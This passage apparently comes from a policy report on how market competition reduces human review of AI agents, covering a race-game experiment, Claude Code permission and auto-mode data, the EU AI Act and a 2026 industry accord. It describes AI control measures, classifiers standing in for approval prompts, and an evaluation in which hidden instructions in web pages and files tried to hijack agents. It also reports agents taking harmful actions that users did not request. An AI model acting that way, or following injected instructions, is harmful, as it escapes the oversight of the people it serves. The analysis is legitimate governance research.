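The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, but the two OpenAI models did not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe on essentially every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at high risk. Its 33% average comes from being unsafe in a third of all races, so the average describes hardly any race the model played. An industry-wide average of human review could be misleading in the same way.

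The models were also much more uniform than people. A method that groups similar sequences of play found 11 recurring patterns. Human players showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5's sequences all fell into two of them. In a separate analysis of what predicts a player's next choice, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Players with similar averages can therefore respond to a rival quite differently.

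Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the level of danger did. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised its Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's tolerance for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. If a company let an AI agent decide when to skip a check, the wording of the agent's instructions might affect its decisions more than anything a competitor did.

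It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story, with letters in place of the words Safe and Unsafe, shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points.

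The same study included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk and group size. The theoretical models give different answers on whether more rivals mean less oversight, and these results do not show which is right.

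### How much review users of coding agents keep

The closest thing to a measured oversight share in real use comes from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action through automatically in 20% of sessions, and that share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

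Users with more experience also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The rise of four percentage points is close to a doubling, although The Decoder summarised it as experienced users not stepping in much more often. Anthropic interprets it as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. Watching adds to the oversight share only if the user stops an action before it takes effect, although intervening later may still limit the damage.

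The curve does not show that the same people loosened control as they learned. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and those who distrusted it may have stopped using it early.

Other settings reduce review without turning it off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

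Some sessions in this market are therefore already at the floor, with no approval gates, while other users still approve commands one by one. Average oversight lies somewhere between, as it did in the race game.

Agents that companies build on Anthropic's models show a similar mixture. Anthropic examined almost a million uses of tools, such as running code or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help.

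The lower figure for complex tasks can be consistent with the lone deployer's cost model, in which tasks with more at stake get more review. Complex tasks are not necessarily more harmful if they go wrong, and a long task takes more effort to review because it has more steps to approve. Anthropic offers a similar explanation, and adds that experienced users may give agents more of the complex work. The numbers are rough because a Claude model did the classifying, and it could not see any review that took place later in the customer's own systems.

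### Trust, fatigue or rivalry

Much of this loosening can be explained without competition. An outside vendor ran a test for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so a formal oversight share of 1 amounted to an effective share between 0.05 and 0.17.

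The results can also be used to estimate how much a human reviewer adds once the classifier is running. The classifier stopped 937 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 143, including only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a person who reviewed every command would stop one more dangerous command for every 175,000 reviewed. Even a deployer without rivals would give up that review to save far less than a minute of work per command, as long as a mistake was not ruinous, so giving it up counts as efficient loosening under the definitions used here.

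This evidence has weaknesses. The test environment was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. People protecting their own files might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. To support the test, it cites data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

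Rivalry may still have played some part. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has introduced its own automated reviewer and reports that it interrupts the user in only about 7% of the chats that use it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. The three competitors may be copying each other in replacing human approval with a classifier, or they may equally be responding to the same improvement in classifiers and the same complaints about constant prompts.

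Competition in this market also gives companies a reason to advertise safety. Anthropic's announcement includes the 25% output gain mentioned earlier and an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which hidden instructions on web pages and in files tried to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent. The comparison is limited because OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer. But a company that publishes such figures expects customers to care about them, and in Tsoy's model, competition raises spending on safety when customers care about it.

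Rivalry can affect the company that makes an AI tool as well as the company that uses it. A toolmaker that wants to look fast may choose a default with fewer approvals, and even customers with no competitors of their own will then review less unless they change it back. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend its new Claude Code default, auto mode, to new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week.

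The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then shortened somewhat. One reason Anthropic suggests for the shortening is that users went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If that is right, people gave the agent more freedom when they were not competing, which would count against the idea that competition lengthens unsupervised work. But this explanation is a guess, and the number of users also doubled in the weeks after the peak, which may have contributed to the change.

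The steady growth in autonomy before January is a little more informative. If the models' ability were the only cause, autonomy should have jumped when more capable models were released, but it rose smoothly across releases. Growing trust and mounting competitive pressure would both produce a smooth rise.

### A written rule for following rivals

Companies rarely state how their precautions depend on a competitor's. OpenAI did so in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective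 than the other developer's.

Safeguards in this sense include more than human review, but the rule has the form of a best response with a positive slope. Suppose three hypothetical developers score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the strength of their safeguards, and the first two follow the rule. The rule forbids either of them to go below the other, so they cannot start a ratchet between themselves. The third can start one, because the rule lets the other two drop to an intermediate level, as long as they stay above the least careful competitor's 0.2.

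The condition about overall risk is less restrictive than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little danger, so a company could judge a large cut acceptable. Dziuda's explanation of why firms keep racing towards AGI uses the same logic, since a firm that would suffer the catastrophe anyway loses less by taking part. A clause of this kind is evidence that a company expects such pressure, but not of how large a cut it would make.

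### Why the effect of competition remains unmeasured

The race experiment varied the danger but kept the rivalry the same, with two players and a prize of 100 points in every group. It therefore cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. The usage data cannot show this either, because they do not record whom users were competing with.

Repeating the experiment without the prize, but with everything else unchanged, would help show whether competition for the prize causes Unsafe play. For players who stick to one action, this would move the two thresholds from 51.5% and 92.1% to about 58% and 70%. At a maximum risk of 90%, universal Unsafe play is an equilibrium with the prize but would not be one without it. If people's Unsafe share at 90% fell well below 56% without the prize, competition for the prize would explain the difference. If the share hardly changed, the cause of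 Unsafe play would more likely be the higher payoff in each round, habit or curiosity. A game in which a single player faces the same risks alone would give an even cleaner baseline.

Deployers may reduce human oversight because less is needed or because competition pushes them to. Distinguishing these reasons in real-world data requires estimating how much oversight each deployer would choose without competition. That amount was changing quickly in 2026, as models improved and classifiers replaced approval prompts.

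Changes to default settings offer one way around this problem. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans but left it optional for enterprise customers while their administrators reviewed it. Some enterprise customers presumably compete with companies on team plans. If these customers then reduced human review faster than other enterprise customers did, the extra reduction would be a response to rivals, because the models and the tool improved for both groups. The comparison would require data on which companies compete, and Anthropic planned to move enterprise customers to the new default within about a month, which leaves little time for a response to appear.

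## Legal minimums, liability and commitments in the models

Governments can try to keep people involved by requiring a minimum oversight share, making deployers pay for more of the harm they cause, or helping them review faster. Each policy changes one term of the illustrative market. The baseline is the market with two companies, a decisiveness of 1 and no external harm (V = 10, g = 1, h = 0 and L = 5), where both companies settle at an autonomy of 0.37.

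| Case | Oversight share | Harm done by each company | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.63 | 0.33 | 4.67 |
| The law requires a share of 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 4.67 |
| The law requires a share of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Each company bears only a quarter of its harm | 0 | 2.50 | 4.38 |
| Dropping all review adds only 25% to speed (g = 0.25) | 0.88 | 0.04 | 4.96 |

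### A required share

A legal minimum of 0.5 changes nothing, because both companies already review more than that. A minimum of 0.8 makes both review more. They slow down equally, so neither loses customers, and each earns more because its errors cost it less. Companies that would never make this change alone might therefore welcome a law that requires it of all of them.

Each company would still gain by secretly breaking the rule. If one returned to an autonomy of 0.37 while its rival obeyed, it would earn 4.99 a year instead of 4.90. An inspector who caught such a breach in one year out of ten could deter it with a fine of about 0.9. At a decisiveness of 4, the same rule benefits the companies much more, raising each one's earnings from 2.50 to 4.90 a year, but a secret breach would add another 1.89. The fine would have to be about 21 times as large, so the rule is hardest to enforce where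 it is most needed.

A minimum can also be too high. If dropping all review saves a company 2 in reviewers' wages, the best common share is 0.6, at which each company earns 5.40. Without any rule, competition lowers the share to 0.31 and each company's profit to 5.18. A law requiring full review would leave each company with 5.00, less than with no law. The law could still be worthwhile if other people bore some of the harm.

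The calculation changes again if the law binds only one of the two companies, perhaps because the other is abroad. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other. At a decisiveness of 1, this temptation is weak in the illustrative market, where the bound company earns 4.58 at a share of 0.8, against 4.67 if neither is bound. At a decisiveness of 4, it earns 1.80 instead of 2.50, so its government would be under much more pressure to loosen the law.

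### Liability, charges and faster review

If each company pays for a quarter of the harm it causes, neither reviews any actions. Both review 38% of actions if they pay for half of the harm, and 63% if they pay for all of it. Their profits also rise from 4.38 when they pay for a quarter to 4.67 when they pay for all, because paying for all of a small harm costs less than paying for a quarter of a large one.

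Full liability does not restore full review, because a company still wins customers by cutting review. To reach an oversight share of 0.8 through liability alone, a court would have to award about 2.1 times the actual damage, or 8.3 times at a decisiveness of 4. Liability also works only if victims notice the harm and trace it to the company, and the company can pay. A company with assets of 5 that causes a loss of 50 bears at most a tenth of it, however much the court awards.

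A charge on unreviewed work does not require proof of harm. If a company paid 1.08 a year for reviewing nothing, and proportionally less for partial review, both companies would choose to review a share of 0.8 of their work. But a regulator has to know the market to set the right charge. If decisiveness turned out to be 4, the same charge would leave the share at 0.14, while a legal minimum of 0.8 would still keep it at 0.8. Han and colleagues, as summarised by Jensen and colleagues, find that taxes on unsafe AI development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

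Better review tools reduce g, the extra speed a company gains by dropping review. If reviewing an action takes as long as doing it, g is 1. If tools cut the review to a quarter of that time, g is 0.25, and both companies raise their oversight share to 0.88. This needs no enforcement because each company benefits from its own choice. The effect lasts only while review speeds up as much as the AI does. If a new model did the work ten times as fast and review took as long as before, g would rise to 2.5 and the share would fall to 0.47.

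### Restraint by one company

If one of the two companies promises to review everything and keeps its word, its rival reduces its AI's autonomy only from 0.37 to 0.36, and the restrained company's market share falls to about 42%. Combined harm still falls by about half, from 0.67 to 0.32, but almost all of the reduction comes from the restrained company itself.

Restraint influences the rival more when decisiveness is 4. The rival would then review 41% of its actions instead of none, and combined harm would fall from 5.0 to 0.87. But the restrained company would keep only 14% of the market, and its profit would fall from 2.50 to 1.35. Few companies could afford such restraint for long.

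Rivals also respond clearly in some published models, though the variables there are research shares and development speeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the other laboratories cut their research by almost a third when one nearly stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, when one firm slows down, its rival does too if both expect to pace. In Polborn's model, one player's restraint reduces the danger only if the others also hold back.

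A leader may instead be able to bargain for restraint. Jensen and colleagues describe a study by Stafford and Trager in which a weaker rival leaves the race in return for some of the leader's technology. The leader has a reason to offer this only if the two are not too close in capability. A similar deal over human review is harder to imagine, because the rival would have to stop competing altogether.

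### Subsidies and the price of computing power

A government that cannot dictate safety might still influence the cost of safety. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every developer. Each developer chooses how much to spend on safety, which resembles an oversight share only if the same budget pays for review.

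When developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance makes safety much harder to achieve. The parameter θ (theta) is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. If performance and these odds each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, doubling both budgets improves the odds by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. A higher price therefore improves safety only when θ is above 1.

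A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable even without a rival, the subsidised developer would keep spending on improving it. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely.

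Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful developer often reduces safety when the developers differ only somewhat. In one of their examples, one developer expects twice as large a loss from a disaster as the other does. A subsidy that halves the price for the less worried developer leads to more safety than the same subsidy for the more worried one, at every value of θ they show. Helping the more worried developer puts pressure on its rival, which cuts safety to keep up. A subsidy for the less worried developer relieves that pressure, and the more worried one is reluctant to cut corners in response.

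The illustrative market can reproduce this. In this example, a careful company bears all the harm it causes, a careless one bears only a quarter, and decisiveness is 1. A subsidy pays for extra capacity that multiplies one company's speed.

| Subsidy | Careful company's oversight share | Careless company's oversight share | Combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.02 | 2.70 |
| Careful company works twice as fast | 0.64 | 0.02 | 2.74 |
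| Careless company works twice as fast | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Careful company works ten times as fast | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The gain from cutting review is proportional to the product of the two companies' market shares, so it is largest when the shares are equal. Without a subsidy, the careful company has 41% of the market. A subsidy that doubles its speed raises its share to 58%, which is slightly closer to an even split, so both companies review slightly less. Doubling the careless company's speed instead raises that company's share to 74%, and competition weakens. Only a very large subsidy to the careful company makes the gap between their shares at least as wide.

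The ranking in the table assumes that a company's harm does not grow with its number of customers. If it did, moving customers to the careful company would reduce harm directly, which could reverse the ranking. The source of harm also matters in Jensen and colleagues' model. When one developer is far too optimistic about how easy safety is, helping its more cautious competitor is always better if only the winner can cause a disaster, but may not be if every developer can.

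The paper describes its claims as robust observations, not proofs, because the model was solved numerically and each claim was tested at a finite number of parameter values. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, although in practice a large subsidy to one of them would probably make others leave.

### Pledging the prize

The windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its prize to good causes, weakens the contest. In the illustrative market, the two companies would get a similar effect by pooling half of all revenue and splitting it equally. They would compete for only half as much money, and the oversight share would rise from 0.63 to 0.79, almost as far as under a required share of 0.8.

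Each company would like the others to sign the clause while it keeps its own prize. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. No company can then gain by refusing to sign while the others are bound, and signing makes sense for a company as long as it prefers a clause that binds everyone to no clause.

Whether firms do better by pledging the prize depends on how much they dislike the causes that would receive it. This dislike is measured on the same scale as enmity, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and will know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a clause, each expects a payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, they choose full safety and each expects 1 minus its dislike of the causes, so pledging everything is worthwhile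 if that dislike is below 0.42. Firms gain more from the pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the limit rises to 0.67, so they would sign even if they liked the causes somewhat less than a rival's victory.

Bova and colleagues also argue that firms rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. Their formulas support this only in part. A leader that would choose a safety level of 0.4 without a clause gains by pledging 71% of the prize to causes it dislikes if it wins at that level, because everyone then chooses full safety and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71. But in 56% of cases in the race between two firms described above, the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway, and the pledge only costs it money. If both firms had pledged the whole prize to causes they disliked at 0.4, the leader would prefer to cancel the clause in 72% of cases.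 Firms would therefore have to sign before they knew who was ahead, and the contract would have to bind the winner.

### Rules that governments have adopted

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

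Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it sets no oversight share, so a deployer could comply by having a person watch and intervene. The closest thing to a numerical minimum applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, which amounts to an oversight share of 1 for those actions, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

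The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts. Until then, Article 14 does not legally limit how far competition can reduce human oversight.

A company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaches, or 15 million euros if that is more. In the illustrative market, 3% of the cheating company's revenue is 0.16 a year at a decisiveness of 1. The company gains 0.09 by breaking a required share of 0.8, so the fine deters it if inspectors catch more than about 55% of breaches. At a decisiveness of 4, the fine is 0.24 and the gain is 1.89, so it would not deter the company even if inspectors caught every breach. Real companies often have turnover in other markets, which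 would make the fine larger than this comparison implies.

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

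Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

The accord sets no speed limit and no penalties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger by making laboratories work harder on safety, but in that model the laboratories would use some of the added safety to go faster. Turning the accord into law would make the controls compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

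The accord could affect human review if the minimum standards include it. A standard requiring a person to approve certain classes of action would work like a required share in the illustrative market, as long as all the companies followed it. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. This may raise antitrust questions, because competitors who agree to work more slowly can look like a cartel. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues for treating standards on safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

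### What a required share can miss

A rule about how many actions people review does not control how well they review them. Suppose that a review done in half the time catches half as many errors, and that the law requires people to review 80% of actions. In the illustrative market, both companies would meet that requirement but rush the reviewers until they caught only 79% of the errors in the actions they reviewed. Effective oversight would be 0.8 × 0.79, or 0.63, the same as before the law. Harm and profits would not change, and the records would show full compliance.

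The rule could even make oversight worse. In the earlier example of selective review, reviewers had time to check the 200 riskiest of 1,000 actions thoroughly and caught 40 of the 50 errors. If a law made the same reviewers look at 800 actions, they would have a quarter of the time for each. If their catch rate fell in proportion, they would catch at most 12 or 13 errors.

A company can also raise the share of actions that a person reviews by changing which actions it counts. If a person reviews 40 of an agent's 100 commands, the share is 0.4. If the company then logs 200 harmless steps, such as opening a file, and has the same person approve them all with one click, the share becomes 240 out of 300, or 0.8. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum for each class of action, but it would have to update the definitions of those classes as new uses of AI appear.

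Inspectors can count approvals from a log, but they can learn little from it about how closely reviewers paid attention. They could check how long each approval took, although a company could make reviewers wait before clicking. It would be better for inspectors to plant errors, a method Yin and colleagues propose as a basis for paying reviewers. With about 250 planted errors, an inspector could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within five percentage points, as long as reviewers did not know when they were being tested.

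The White House Accord does not require any such test. Business Standard notes that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies hire their own auditors. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness. The accord also does not require companies to publish the results, so a company that kept thorough review could not use the audits to confirm that its rivals were doing the same.
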